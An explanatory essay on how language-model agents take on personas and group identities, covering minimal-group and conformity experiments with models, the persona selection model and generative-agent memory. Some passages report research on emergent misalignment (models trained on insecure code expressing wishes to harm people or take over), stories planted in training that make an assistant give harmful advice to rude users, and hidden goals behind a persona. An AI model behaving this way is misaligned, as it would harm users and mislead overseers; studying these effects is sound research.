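# How language model agents take on identities from context, and whether an adopted persona changes their reasoning

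## Identities, personas and groups: the terms of the question

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, can speak and act as many different characters. One line in its instructions can make it answer as a nurse in Ohio, a loyal member of a political party or the tester on a team of programmers. Researchers call these characters personas and use them to stand in for survey respondents, to populate simulated societies and to divide work among several copies of a model. They disagree about how much a persona changes beyond the model's manner of speaking, and whether it alters what the model concludes and whom it believes.

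Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, gave a model an arbitrary group identity. They told it, "You have been assigned to Group Blue," and said that the other participants belonged to Group Blue or Group Green. After reading the others' answers, the model had to answer a question with one correct answer, such as which of several lines was the same length as a given line. In one version, the Blue participants agreed on a wrong answer and a single Green participant gave the right one. The colours don't indicate who is more likely to be right, so if the model gives the same correct answer less weight when it comes from a Green participant than when it comes from a Blue one, the label is responsible.

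### Models, assistants and agents

A language model takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that might come next. A program picks one, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. In pre-training, developers run the model over an enormous body of text and adjust its weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) to raise the probability of each actual next token, which means lowering the sum of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) over all positions t in the text. This formula has no term for who is writing. But the text comes from novelists, physicists, forum users and liars, who continue the same sentence differently, so a model predicts better if it can infer from the earlier words what sort of person is writing.

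A model fresh from pre-training may answer a question with more questions, because lists of questions are common in its data. Developers therefore train it further, first on sample conversations in which a helpful assistant replies, and then with reinforcement learning, which makes answers more probable when human raters or automatic checks score them well. The resulting model's default persona is the Assistant, a helpful and fairly polite character that describes itself as an AI.

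Companies that build on such a model usually write a system prompt, which is text placed before the user's first message that sets out the model's job, its rules and often its character. Soffer and colleagues put their sentence about Group Blue in the system prompt. This doesn't change the model's weights, so a Blue participant and a Green participant can be the same network. If they are, they differ only in their context, the text the model is given when it answers.

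A model becomes an agent when a program runs it in a loop with memory, tools or other agents. The model writes a step, and the program carries it out (for example, by running code or passing a message to another agent), adds the result to the context and calls the model again. Memory usually means stored text, from which the program copies relevant passages back into the context. When an agent in a loop misjudges a source, the mistake affects what it does as well as what it writes, as when it ignores another agent's correction and runs the faulty code. Researchers often use "agent" more loosely, as in the Blue and Green experiment, where the deciding model replies to a single prompt containing its supposed peers' answers.

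### What tells a model who it is

An identity cue is anything in the context that tells a model who it is. The experiments use several kinds:

- A described persona. Lei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Truth or Tribe*, took theirs from a public collection of more than a million invented Americans of varied ages, occupations, interests and personality traits.
- A group label, such as Group Blue, with no description of the group.
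- Memories. An agent playing a shopkeeper may find in its context a note that it quarrelled with a neighbour last week. The simulated townspeople known as generative agents owe much of their identity to notes like this.
- A history of interaction. Suppose the context holds ten rounds of a game in which the player whose part the model takes shared points only with Blues. No line states an allegiance, but the record implies one.
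- The model's real identity. Soffer and colleagues told models, truthfully, that they were AI assistants in a study with both AI and human participants. In another condition they named the model's own family and set it against GPT models. They used real groups here so that the models would not be playing a role.

These cues differ in how much they convey besides an identity. A described persona comes with facts, so if the persona is a cardiologist and the question concerns the heart, a changed answer may simply be good role-play. A history of interaction also supplies a pattern of behaviour, so a model that keeps favouring Blues might be acting as a Blue or continuing the pattern. A bare label adds the least. Psychologists call a group defined only by an arbitrary label, with no history, interest or belief behind it, a minimal group. Even so, mentioning groups in a task where they are irrelevant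 is a fairly strong hint that someone expects them to matter.

### What it means for reasoning to change

When people say that a persona changes a model's reasoning, they sometimes mean that it changes the model's accuracy on tasks where the identity is irrelevant. For example, a model given the persona of a nurse might solve more or fewer algebra problems than it did without the persona. Such a difference would be odd and would matter in practice, but it would not show where in the reasoning the persona helped or hurt.

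A different claim is that the persona changes the weight the model gives to evidence or to sources. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes this precise. Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B, which the agent on its own finds equally likely, and a peer who is right four times in five endorses A. The agent should multiply its odds on A by the ratio

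P(peer endorses A | A is right) / P(peer endorses A | A is wrong) = 0.8 / 0.2 = 4,

which takes A from 50% to 80%. An agent that allows a Green peer with the same record a ratio of only 2 is discounting that peer, and stops at 67%. At a ratio of 1 it ignores the Green altogether. Below 1 it moves away from A because a Green endorsed it.

When an experimenter assigns colours at random, an agent should give the views of Blues and Greens equal weight. Real groups, however, may deserve different weights. In *Social Influence and Group Identity*, the psychologist Russell Spears (2021) considers it rational to defer to a group whose expertise bears on the topic, which seems right. Unequal weights therefore count as bias only if the groups are arbitrary or the experimenter has otherwise made the sources equally reliable. Unequal weights can also raise accuracy by luck. If the Greens are always wrong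 in a test, an agent that ignores them will look independent, and the test cannot distinguish prejudice from good judgment.

The remaining possibility is that the written reasons change but the answer doesn't. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A model with a Blue label might choose line B after writing about its teammates, while the same model without the label might choose line B after writing about length. How much this matters depends on whether the written reasoning helped produce the answer. There is reason to be cautious about assuming it did, since Soffer and colleagues cite earlier work in which models' written reasoning left out the social cues that had influenced them.

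Disliking an out-group, meaning those who do not share the agent's stated group, differs from discounting what its members say. A model playing a football supporter might write insults about a rival club's fans and still trust one of them for directions to the station. Another model might never adopt an answer from a Green, even if it never writes an unkind word about Greens. Lei and colleagues likewise separate earlier studies of shifting attitudes from what they regard as the stricter question of whether an agent prefers a similar peer's answer to the correct one. In what follows, out-group information means a claim, answer or argument that comes from the out-group, not information about it.

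Soffer and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Joseph Marks and others, who found that people gave too little weight to out-group judgments even on tasks where those judgments were more accurate than their own group's.

### The human experiments behind the model experiments

Most of the designs in this field come from social psychology. The minimal group design comes from Henri Tajfel's experiments of around 1970, described in *Minimal Group Effect* by Sánchez-Zavala, Corral Frías and Lucas. Tajfel and colleagues had 14- and 15-year-olds guess the number of dots on a screen, or choose between paintings by Klee and Kandinsky. They then privately told each participant which group he belonged to, claiming that his answers had determined the group when it was assigned at random. No participant knew who else was in his group. Each then divided money between anonymous others by choosing from a table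 of paired payoffs.

The participants favoured their own group, even when this meant that the two groups received less in total. For example, someone might choose 12 for their own group and 8 for the other over 17 for their own and 20 for the other. A 2025 study found favouritism in all 20 countries it covered, though the size of the effect varied. But Tajfel measured how people treat an out-group, and his participants never had to decide whether to believe anyone.

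Tajfel then worked with John Turner to develop social identity theory, the theory that people draw part of their sense of who they are from their groups and so want those groups to compare well with others. Turner's later self-categorization theory is more directly about belief. As Spears explains it, when a group identity is salient, people assume that fellow members see the world much as they do, and so treat what those members say as informative. This explanation rivals an older one, normative influence, in which people go along with a group to win approval or avoid disapproval, whatever they privately think.

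Solomon Asch ran the classic test of conformity, which is giving up one's own answer for the one that peers endorse. *Opinions and Social Pressure* (1955) describes how he seated a student among six to eight others who were secretly working for the experimenter. They all matched lines by length, aloud and in turn, and on 12 of 18 rounds the others unanimously named a line that was plainly wrong. People matching the lines under ordinary conditions erred less than 1% of the time, but Asch's 123 students went along with the wrong answer in 36.8% of their choices. Errors rose from 3.6% with one opponent to 13.6% with two and 31.8% with three, and larger groups added little. Later accounts, including *Conformity*, by Adetula, Adetula and colleagues, usually give the overall rate as 32%.

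When one other person answered truthfully, errors fell to a quarter of what a unanimous majority produced. Soffer and colleagues, citing Asch's earlier report of 1951, give a drop from roughly 32% to 5.5%. Errors also fell, to 9%, when a lone dissenter chose a line even further from the truth than the majority's, which suggests that much of the benefit came from the break in unanimity.

Asch's result holds up but is easy to exaggerate. Jetten and Hornsey (2014), in *The line between conformity and resistance*, point out that his participants dissented about twice as often as they conformed. Franzen and Mader, in *The power of social influence* (2023), found an error rate of 33% in a close replication, and 25% when they paid participants for correct answers. In Asch's interviews, participants who had conformed gave very different reasons. Some had decided that they were wrong and the group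 was right, while others said they had not wanted to spoil the experimenter's results.

Abrams, Wetherell and colleagues (1990), in *Knowing what to think by knowing who you are*, added group membership to Asch's procedure. Researchers who experiment on models copy this study most directly. According to *Abrams et al (1990)*, on the study site InThinking, fifty psychology students took part, each alongside three confederates introduced either as fellow psychology students or as students of ancient history. The confederates gave a unanimous wrong answer on nine of 18 trials. Some participants answered aloud, and others wrote their answers privately. The average number of conforming answers, out of nine, was as follows.

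| Majority | Participant answers aloud | Participant answers privately |
|---|---|---|
| In-group (psychology) | 5.23 (58%) | 3.00 (33%) |
| Out-group (ancient history) | 0.75 (8%) | 2.33 (26%) |

Soffer and colleagues summarise this as a rise from an identity-neutral baseline of 32% to 58% with an in-group majority, and a fall to 8% with an out-group majority. The 58% and 8% are correct for answers given aloud. The 32% is the rate for the whole experiment, 138 conforming answers out of 432. It is close to Asch's figure, so the comparison is not absurd, but the study has no neutral baseline from which to measure a rise or a fall, because all four conditions had group labels.

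The right-hand column matters more. When participants answered privately, the difference between the two majorities was not statistically significant. Much of the gap therefore seems to depend on who was listening, although participants also reported that in-group confederates made them less certain, which fits the idea that they treated their own group's answers as evidence. When researchers invent the groups for an experiment, group membership can have very little effect on people's judgments. In *Peer influence*, a study of 24 people estimating numbers of dots, participants matched an in-group member's estimate on 67.8% of trials and an out-group member's on 65.4%. A model that receives a written list of peer answers and replies once has no peers listening, so the private human answers are the closer comparison. They offer little precedent for a wide gap between Blues and Greens, if the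 model shows one.

Motivated reasoning is weighing evidence to reach a desired conclusion, here one that suits the reasoner's group. The concept owes much to the psychologist Ziva Kunda, who distinguished accuracy goals from directional goals in 1990. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (Pate, He and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with a policy proposed by a voter's party. A voter with an accuracy goal considers how strong the arguments are, while one with a directional goal wants to agree with the party and reads the arguments accordingly. The paper also describes a 2014 study in which Toby Bolsen and colleagues asked people about a 2007 American energy law. Participants who expected to justify their party affiliation moved toward their party's position, while those who expected to justify their opinion of the law answered much like a control group.

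A person can discount a source without having a directional goal. Someone who rejects a Green's answer may be trying hard to get the right answer but wrongly believe that Greens are usually mistaken, or may simply hate the idea of a Green being right. The rejection alone doesn't show whether the person is reasoning toward a conclusion they want.

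## Three accounts of what a model does when it is given an identity

Suppose a model in Group Blue gives too little weight to a correct answer from a Green participant. One explanation is that the model is playing a character who is loyal to Group Blue. Another is that it is imitating behaviour it has observed, such as Blues favouring Blues in the record of an earlier game. A third, held by sceptics, is that the experiment itself produces the effect, because the model recognises a famous study from its training text or because the prompt encourages it to show loyalty.

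Which account is correct affects what a company should check if it wants impartial agents. If loyalty comes with a character, the company should check the personas it writes. If agents copy their group, it should check what is in their memories. If the effect is an artefact, agents doing ordinary work may not show it at all.

### Enacting a character

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), published in February by Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, is the fullest statement of the character account. It starts with pre-training. In one example, Linda asks a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. To predict how the story continues, a model has to keep track of what Linda knows and what David wants. Pre-training on many such texts therefore teaches a model to write as many different characters, including real people,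 fictional ones and earlier AI systems.

On this view, later training leaves that ability in place and works on a single character, the Assistant. A chat program presents each conversation to the model as a dialogue between a user and an assistant, and the model writes the assistant's lines. Training refines the model's picture of the Assistant's personality, preferences, beliefs and goals. To predict what a chatbot will do, one should therefore ask what the Assistant is like. Marks and colleagues think it reasonable to talk about the Assistant's beliefs as one talks about David's, even if it is a mistake to attribute beliefs to the network that produces both characters.

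They claim no originality for this. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, had already argued that a model infers from a text what its author probably believes and wants, and predicts the next words accordingly. Andreas illustrated the point with an invented encyclopedia. A third of its authors believed one set of propositions (A), a third believed a different set (B), and the rest believed everything in both, contradictions included. Each article consisted of ten propositions by one unnamed author. The probability of the next proposition therefore depends on who is likely to be writing:

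P(next | text so far) = Σₐ P(next | author a) × P(author a | text so far),

where the sum runs over the three types of author.

Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 of these articles without author labels. The articles it generated contradicted one another, but about two thirds were each consistent with either an A author or a B author, much as in the original encyclopedia. From the network's internal state at the fifth token, a simple classifier could identify the type of author with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set the internal state to its average for A articles, the network generated A propositions 89% of the time.

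A persona in a prompt should work in the same way, by shifting the probabilities over authors before the model writes anything. In an example from Andreas, GPT-3 continued a story about a physicist named Pat by having Pat correctly predict that a bowling ball and a leaf would fall at the same rate in a vacuum. When Pat was instead described as someone who had never seen the demonstration, GPT-3 had Pat predict that the ball would land first. It then explained why Pat was wrong, so the network could still produce the right answer.

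Marks and colleagues also credit the pseudonymous writer janus, who in 2022 distinguished a model from the characters it produces, and *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023), by Murray Shanahan and colleagues. The paper compares a chatbot to someone answering in a game of twenty questions who never settles on an object but keeps each answer consistent with the ones before. Similarly, a model keeps a range of possible roles open instead of committing to one at the start of a conversation, and each new sentence rules some of them out.

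#### Training as evidence about a character

The character account also implies that training a model to produce a certain reply should make it more like the sort of character who would give that reply. Emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues reported in 2025, fits this well. Training a model to write insecure code in answer to simple programming requests led it to express a wish to harm people or take over the world. The code contains nothing about world domination, but someone who slips security holes into other people's software is more likely than most to be malicious.

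Bayes' rule shows how a little code could do so much. With invented numbers, suppose the model starts with a 2% probability that the Assistant is malicious and 98% that it is careful and honest. A malicious programmer would write insecure code unasked half the time, and a careful one 1% of the time. After one such example the odds are

(0.50 / 0.01) × (0.02 / 0.98) ≈ 1,

so the probability of malice has risen from 2% to about 50%. Now suppose the user had asked for insecure code. Both programmers would probably supply it, the first ratio would be close to 1, and the probability would stay near 2%. Researchers have found just this pattern. When they add an explicit request for insecure code to the training prompts, a technique called inoculation prompting, the model learns from the same code without becoming broadly misaligned. Any explanation that looks only at the code will struggle with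 that result.

Other findings also support this account. Training a model to use archaic names for birds led it to give the number of US states as 38, as if the Assistant lived in the nineteenth century. Wang and colleagues found a pattern of internal activity in GPT-4o that strongly controls emergent misalignment, and the same pattern appears when the model processes quotations from morally dubious characters in ordinary text. Marks and colleagues also cite work on an "Assistant Axis", a direction in a network's internal activity that tracks how Assistant-like its current persona is. This direction exists before chat training.

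All this concerns lasting changes to the Assistant, but most identity cues don't change the weights. *Story Imprinting* (2026) helps to connect the two. It trained models on short stories in which helpful human characters abruptly started talking about bees when told not to do something, while dismissive ones talked about crows. After training, the Assistant adopted the bee habit more often than the crow habit in ordinary chats. But when a system prompt gave the model an unhelpful, dismissive persona, it more often adopted the crow habit. The paper calls this the affinity effect. This effect is close to what the character account needs, since a description in the prompt influenced which learned habit appeared, even though the description didn't mention birds or insects.

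The habits can be harmful and can be rare in the training stories. In another experiment, GPT-4.1 was trained on 6,000 stories. In 100 of them, a helper responded to an insult with subtly harmful advice. The resulting Assistant gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations with a rude user and in none with a polite one. Without those 100 stories, the rate with rude users was below 1%.

*Story Imprinting* suggests, however, that its results may conflict with the persona selection model, because the stories contained only humans and still changed an AI character. When an assistant tells a story about a treacherous adviser, this shows that it can tell stories, but isn't evidence that it is treacherous. A defender of the persona selection model could answer that a language model builds its picture of the Assistant partly from human characters, so learning about similar humans changes that picture.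 This seems plausible, but it loosens the original claim that each reply is evidence about whoever gave it.

#### Is there anything behind the persona?

Marks and colleagues leave open whether the persona is the only thing in a chatbot that has goals. At one extreme is the "shoggoth" view, in which the network is an alien creature that wears the Assistant as a mask, has its own goals, and could drop the mask. At the other extreme, the network is like an operating system on which the Assistant runs, and has no more goals than the laws of physics do. They also describe an intermediate possibility, in which a simple "router" picks whichever persona best serves some aim from training, such as keeping users engaged, even if none of the personas has that aim.

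Their evidence doesn't settle the matter. In one test, a user's message proposed a harmless probability problem if a coin came up heads and a plan to poison a city's water if it came up tails. When the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 complete the user's message with the result of the toss, it wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across many versions of the test, the model from before chat training typically gave each result about half the probability. The Assistant's preferences had somehow affected text in the user's message. But when Claude Opus 4.6 received a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, it continued the text as if it were part of a programming file, which a hidden agent with steady goals presumably wouldn't do.

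A group identity might change how a model reasons, or only what it writes. A model playing a Blue might weigh a Green's answer as a Blue would, or it might weigh the answer impartially and then write what a Blue would write. Marks and colleagues give a similar example, in which a model is trained to deny any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. The model might learn to play a well-informed character who lies, or it might switch to an honest character whose knowledge stops in 2020, and its replies would be the same in either case.

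A more general worry is that the character account can accommodate too many results. Asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 reasoned that it does, answered that it doesn't, and then corrected itself. People rarely do this. Marks and colleagues suggest that the model was trying to portray the Assistant and failing, like an actor with contradictory stage directions. That may be right, but if every inhuman mistake can be explained as bad acting, then inhuman mistakes can't count against the account. Inoculation prompting supports the account better, because there the account implies the direction of the result.

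Marks and colleagues write mainly about the Assistant, but their account extends easily to groups. If a model has learned from its training text that ardent party members distrust the other party's claims, adopting the persona of one should bring that distrust with it, just as malice came with insecure code. The persona of a scrupulous judge should bring fairness. The effect of a bare label is harder to predict. "You have been assigned to Group Blue" rules out very few characters, so the loyalty it brings should be weak, unless the model has learned from its training text that people who receive such labels become partisans. It may well have learned this, since textbooks have retold Tajfel's experiments for decades.

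### Imitating what the group has done

Chen (2026) argues in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* that agents favour their own group because they have watched its members favour each other. This explanation does not require the agent to have acquired a social identity or any attachment to the group.

On Chen's account, if the record in an agent's context shows Blues repeatedly giving more points to Blues, the agent does the same. When it meets a Blue it has never played with, it has no record of that individual, so it goes by the label and treats the stranger as Blues in the record treat other Blues. If the record shows that a particular Green was generous and a particular Blue was stingy, an agent that can keep track of individuals should go by their conduct and favour the Green.

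The account is attractive because it assumes little. Pre-training rewards a model for continuing whatever pattern its context contains, and a log of Blues favouring Blues is a pattern. The account also predicts something few people would otherwise have expected, which is that an agent that has seen its own group favour the other group should do the same. Chen found this in all eighteen models tested, though the size of the reversal varied greatly.

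The character account can also explain this, because the record is part of the context, and context is evidence about who is speaking. An agent whose group is generous to outsiders is probably generous itself. The two accounts make different predictions when the evidence about character conflicts with the behaviour in the record, as when a prompt describes a fierce Blue loyalist but the record shows Blues giving everything away to Greens. They may also differ over whose behaviour matters. An agent's own past choices are the best clue to its character, while conformity to a group should depend more on what the other members did.

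Observing a pattern isn't always enough for an agent to imitate it, however. In *Reading the Room* (2026), a newcomer joined a community whose debates followed a hidden norm. One version of the newcomer could consult a record of the last ten debates, including correct uses of the norm, but had no component designed to look for norms. Its accuracy never rose above 0.3, and even with a Claude Sonnet model it largely failed to follow the norm. Adding such a component helped considerably. Chen's agents had an easier task, since their logs gave each player's group and the number of points transferred. The imitation account is thus more credible where the pattern is easy to see, which may not be the case in a system where agents exchange long messages about code.

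A more important gap for the present question is that Chen measured how agents share points, not whom they believe. The account applies to out-group information only if agents copy trust in the same way, so that a Blue discounts a Green's answers after seeing other Blues dismiss them. In that case, a Blue that has not seen such dismissals should treat Blues and Greens alike, and should come to trust a Green who has often been right.

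### An artefact of the experiment

Unlike the human participants in the studies of Asch and Tajfel, who did not know how the studies were supposed to turn out, language models were trained on text about those studies. The most direct statement of this problem came in a dispute over a different experiment. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024), models played a naming game. Two players at a time each picked a name from a list, earning 100 points if they matched and losing 50 if they didn't. The program then paired them with other players. Whole populations came to agree on one name without anyone coordinating them.

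Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, criticised the simulation partly because it shortened a player's list to the matching name after each success, which made further matches more likely. Their main objection was that the models might be reproducing descriptions of such games from their training data. They described the game to fourteen models, ten times each, and asked what it resembled, what to do after a success and how it would end. Most models identified it as a coordination game and repeating the successful name as the best move. Fewer, though still many, predicted that everyone would converge. The same data could therefore come from a population of models that spontaneously forms a convention or from one that reproduces the research literature.

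The original researchers answered in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025). They found that the models treated the game as having a single opponent. With one opponent, it makes sense to stick with the first name that works, but if everyone in a population did so rigidly, different pairs would settle on different names and the population would never agree on one. Small committed minorities could also overturn an established name, which shouldn't happen if the models were following a script that ends in stable agreement. Populations of different models also differed in which names they preferred and how strongly.

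This is a good defence of the naming game, but it doesn't apply well to experiments on group loyalty. Flint Ashery and colleagues chose a coordination game because prior knowledge doesn't show which name should win. They contrast it with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. People's behaviour in that game is well documented, and when the researchers tried it informally on models in early 2024, most of the models' responses cited the existing literature as the basis for their choices. Minimal group experiments are more like the ultimatum game, because anyone who has read about them knows which group the participants favoured.

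#### How common the problem is

*The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), by Zhou, Huang and colleagues, shows how widespread such problems are. The September 2026 version assesses 576 simulations from 350 papers against six requirements. The agents should have varied profiles, really interact and keep lasting memories. The prompts should not steer them toward a result, the models should be unable to tell what the study is testing, and the researchers should compare the results with data from real people. At least 91.1% of the studies failed at least one requirement, and only 14 met all six.

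Given only a study's instructions, six frontier models correctly identified its purpose in 65.2% of cases, and in about 84% of cases for studies of conformity and peer influence. The average was 50.8% in a pilot with older models and 39 papers, so the problem may well get worse as models improve. The same six models judged that about half of the prompts steered agents excessively, but this figure is less reliable because the models agreed only moderately with human judges and tended to flag harmless descriptions of personality.

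Zhou and colleagues also repeated five experiments with the faults corrected. In a simulation of fake news, the original prompt had told agents to display confirmation bias. Without that instruction, the share of agents who believed the news fell from 56% to 33%. Another study had tested Heider's balance theory, which holds, roughly, that the enemy of my enemy is my friend. When the prompt listed who was friends with whom, models cited Heider in their reasoning and produced balanced relationships 60.7% of the time, compared with 34.4% when they had to work out the friendships from conversation. Agents who befriended two agents who were enemies of each other often remarked on the awkwardness and stayed friends with both.

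The replication most relevant to out-group information tested herd behaviour. The original study told a model how many others had chosen each answer, as many conformity experiments do. In the new version, the model joined a round-table discussion and had to infer the others' opinions from what they wrote. The odds that it would change its answer were about one and a half times as high in the original. This may be because the new version was harder to recognise, but it also gave vaguer information about the majority, and a sensible agent would be less influenced by a vague impression than by an exact count.

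Zhou and colleagues' results support a milder claim than the one they sometimes make, that the original effects were illusions. A third of the agents still believed the fake news, and in a simulation of growing friendship networks the corrected version gave much the same result as the original. A model may also be able to name an experiment when asked and still respond to the task itself, so recognizing the experiment doesn't prove that the recognition influenced its response. The explicit references to Heider are better evidence of influence, because there the theory appeared in the reasoning that led to the choice.

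A model can also produce an artefact without recognising anything. In the usual minimal group task for models, the agent splits points between a Blue and a Green and keeps none. Because the agent has nothing at stake and only the colours to go on, favouring its own colour is an obvious way to go along with the task. Chen accepts this explanation for bare labels, having found that their effect shrank sharply once agents could keep points, and attributes only the additional effect of a history to imitation. Chen also reports that Muralidharan, Kwak and An, in *Behavior is not enough* (2026), want claims of emergence to rest on ablations, which remove the supposed cause to see whether the effect disappears.

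### Where the predictions differ

Different accounts can be true of different experiments, and more than one can be partly true of the same experiment. A model that recognises Asch's study and gives the wrong answer might also be enacting a character, a participant in that study. Scripted histories are a good way to separate the accounts. Chen points out that a model reciting minimal group theory would not start favouring the out-group because other members of its own group had done so. This is a strong argument against memorisation but a weaker one against prompting, since ten rounds of Blues favouring Greens also give the model a fairly clear cue about what to do next.

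The following predictions are for each account in its pure form, and several are extrapolations beyond what its defenders have written.

| | Character enactment | Imitation of observed behaviour | Artefact of the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | Loyalty lasts while the context still points to the same character, and fades as contrary evidence builds up. | Loyalty lasts while the record shows it, and changes when the group's behaviour does. | The effect lasts while the experiment is recognisable or the prompt invites it. |
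| Irrelevant tasks | Performance changes wherever the character's other traits bear on the task. | Nothing changes unless the record shows the group doing such tasks differently. | Changes depend on wording and on hints that the identity should matter. |
| Out-group sources | A partisan discounts them and a fair-minded character doesn't. A bare label does little. | The agent discounts them if it has seen its group do so, but a source's own good record can win it over. | The agent discounts them in textbook set-ups and much less in disguised ones. |
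| Real costs | A loyal character gives up points for its group, and a selfish one doesn't. | A bare label does little, but a history of favouritism still has a large effect. | Effects that a costless prompt invited shrink or disappear. Memorised ones may remain. |
| Scripted counter-examples (own group favours the other) | A character described as loyal resists, at least at first. | The agent favours the other group too. | A memorised result stays the same, while an agent following hints in the prompt reverses. |

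## Keeping an identity over time: generative agents and their successors

A language model retains nothing between calls, so a program has to rely on stored memories to keep an agent the same person from one day to the next. In *Generative Agents*, Park, Morris and colleagues (2023) described an early and much-copied way to do this. They ran 25 characters on GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT, for two simulated days in Smallville, a virtual village in the style of the computer game The Sims.

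Each character began as a one-paragraph description. John Lin's paragraph describes a pharmacist who loves helping people, lives with his wife Mei and son Eddy, and likes discussing local politics with his colleague Tom Moreno. The program split the paragraph at its semicolons and stored each phrase as a memory, in the same list as everything that later happened to John.

### Storing and retrieving memories

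Park and colleagues call this list the memory stream. Each entry is a sentence stored with the time the program created it and the time the agent last used it. Most entries are observations of things such as the agent's own actions, a neighbour's actions, or an empty refrigerator.

The stream soon grows too long for the prompt, and summarising all of it gives bland results. When Isabella Rodriguez, who works at the café, had only such a summary to go on, she answered a question about her passions by talking about collaboration and cleanliness. The program therefore picks out a few memories for each situation, using the formula

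score = recency + importance + relevance.

Recency is 0.995ʰ, where h is the number of simulated hours since the agent last retrieved the memory. Importance is a whole number from 1 to 10, which the language model assigns when the memory is formed. It gave 2 to cleaning a room and 8 to asking a crush out on a date. Relevance is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the memory and the current situation. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, and texts with similar meanings get lists that point in similar directions. The program rescales each score so that the lowest value among the memories becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, adds the three scores with equal weight, and puts the memories with the highest totals into the prompt.

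Here is an example with invented numbers. A shopkeeper has three memories, and a neighbour comes in to ask for credit.

| Memory | Hours since last retrieved | Recency | Importance | Relevance | Rescaled sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarrelled with the neighbour | 168 | 0.431 | 8 | 0.80 | 0 + 1 + 1 = 2.00 |
| The neighbour said good morning | 24 | 0.887 | 3 | 0.70 | 0.81 + 0.17 + 0.80 = 1.78 |
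| Restocked the shelves | 1 | 0.995 | 2 | 0.30 | 1 + 0 + 0 = 1.00 |

If the prompt has room for only one memory, it includes the quarrel, and the model decides about the credit based on that alone. If there is room for two, the prompt also includes the neighbour's civility yesterday. Retrieving a memory updates the time used to score its recency, so the week-old quarrel will count as recent the next time the neighbour comes in. This helps keep an identity steady, but it would also prolong a grudge.

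### From observations to a self-description

Observations alone didn't give the agents much insight into themselves. One agent, a sociology student named Klaus Mueller, had to choose an acquaintance to spend an hour with. He chose Wolfgang, a dormitory neighbour he met often but only in passing.

Park and colleagues added a step called reflection. When the importance scores of recent events add up to more than 150, which happened two or three times a simulated day, the program gives the model the agent's latest 100 memories and asks for three broad questions that those memories could answer. It retrieves memories for each question, then asks the model for five insights and the numbers of the memories that support them. One insight was that Klaus is dedicated to his research. The program stores each insight as a new memory, and later reflections can build on it. With reflections available,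 Klaus chose Maria Lopez, who was also doing research.

Reflections then shape the agent's description of itself. At regular intervals, the program searches the stream for the agent's core characteristics, current occupation and feelings about recent progress. The model summarises the results, and the program adds the agent's name, age and basic traits. The program puts this short description in the prompts that generate the agent's plans, reactions and speech. If Klaus spends a day in the library, the model may write a reflection that he is dedicated. His description will then include this, and the model will probably plan another day in the library.

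The model first outlines the day in five to eight parts, then divides these into hours and then into stretches of 5 to 15 minutes. It revises the plan when something unexpected happens. Without a plan, Klaus would have lunch at 12:00, again at 12:30 and again at 1:00, because having lunch is a sensible thing to do at each of those times.

A generative agent's consistency is therefore hard to attribute to one cause. If an agent stays the same for two days, that is evidence for both the character account and the imitation account, because its prompt contains both a description of a character and a record of past conduct to imitate.

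In Smallville, the program updated the self-description without asking the agents whether they had changed. In *MicroVerse*, Ng, Joshi and colleagues (2026) put that question to their 25 agents, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5 and competed for water on a grid. Each agent had a fixed profile of its values, moral limits, personality and goals, and a copy it could edit whenever it reflected. In three short runs, lowering the importance total that triggers reflection from 150 to 80 and then to 40 raised the number of agents that edited their profiles from one to two to five.

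In a separate set of longer runs, the agents added 111 moral limits, 27 of which concerned self-deception. One agent wrote, "I will not rationalize inaction as strategy." Such remarks are weak evidence of introspection, because the prompt showed the model an old and a current profile and asked whether it had changed. Ng and colleagues acknowledge that this encourages them. They also warn that a rewritten profile doesn't show that the agent behaves differently. An agent named Hale rewrote its profile five times in one run and never completed a trade.

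### What the raters judged

To test their design, Park and colleagues interviewed the agents at the end of the two days about themselves, their memories, their plans, how they would react to events such as a burning breakfast, and what they thought of the people they had met. One hundred people each watched a replay of one agent's life and ranked five sets of answers by how believable they were. One set came from the full system, three came from versions with different parts switched off, and a crowdworker who had watched the same replay wrote the fifth in the agent's voice. The researchers converted the rankings into ratings using TrueSkill, a system devised for multiplayer games in which two players with equal ratings should each win about half the time.

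| Source of the answers | TrueSkill rating |
|---|---|
| Full system | 29.89 |
| No reflection | 26.88 |
| No reflection or planning | 25.64 |
| Crowdworkers | 22.95 |
| No observations, reflection or planning | 21.21 |

Every pairwise difference was statistically significant except the one between the crowdworkers and the agents without any memory. Plain observations raised the rating most, by 4.4 points, compared with 3.0 for reflection and 1.2 for planning. The weaker versions drew on memories that the full system had collected, so the test may understate what each part contributes. The test doesn't show that the agents played a part better than people can, because the researchers wanted only basic competence from the crowdworkers and didn't hire actors or writers.

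The ratings measure believability, not correct reasoning. An answer can be in character and still be false, or be true for reasons the character never considered. The experiment shows that memory helps a model sound like the same person throughout, but not whether Klaus weighs evidence differently from John.

### Missed memories, gossip and borrowed interests

The full system still made mistakes when it failed to retrieve facts that were in an agent's memory stream. One agent, Rajiv Patel, had heard that Sam Moore was running for mayor, but told the interviewer he hadn't been following the election closely. Another, Tom, remembered that he meant to discuss the election with Isabella at her Valentine's Day party, but wasn't sure there was a party.

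Other answers included details that the agents had no basis for. Isabella said that Sam would make an announcement the next day, though the two had never discussed one. Yuriko described her neighbour Adam Smith as the author of *The Wealth of Nations*, a detail that came from the model's knowledge of an economist with the same name.

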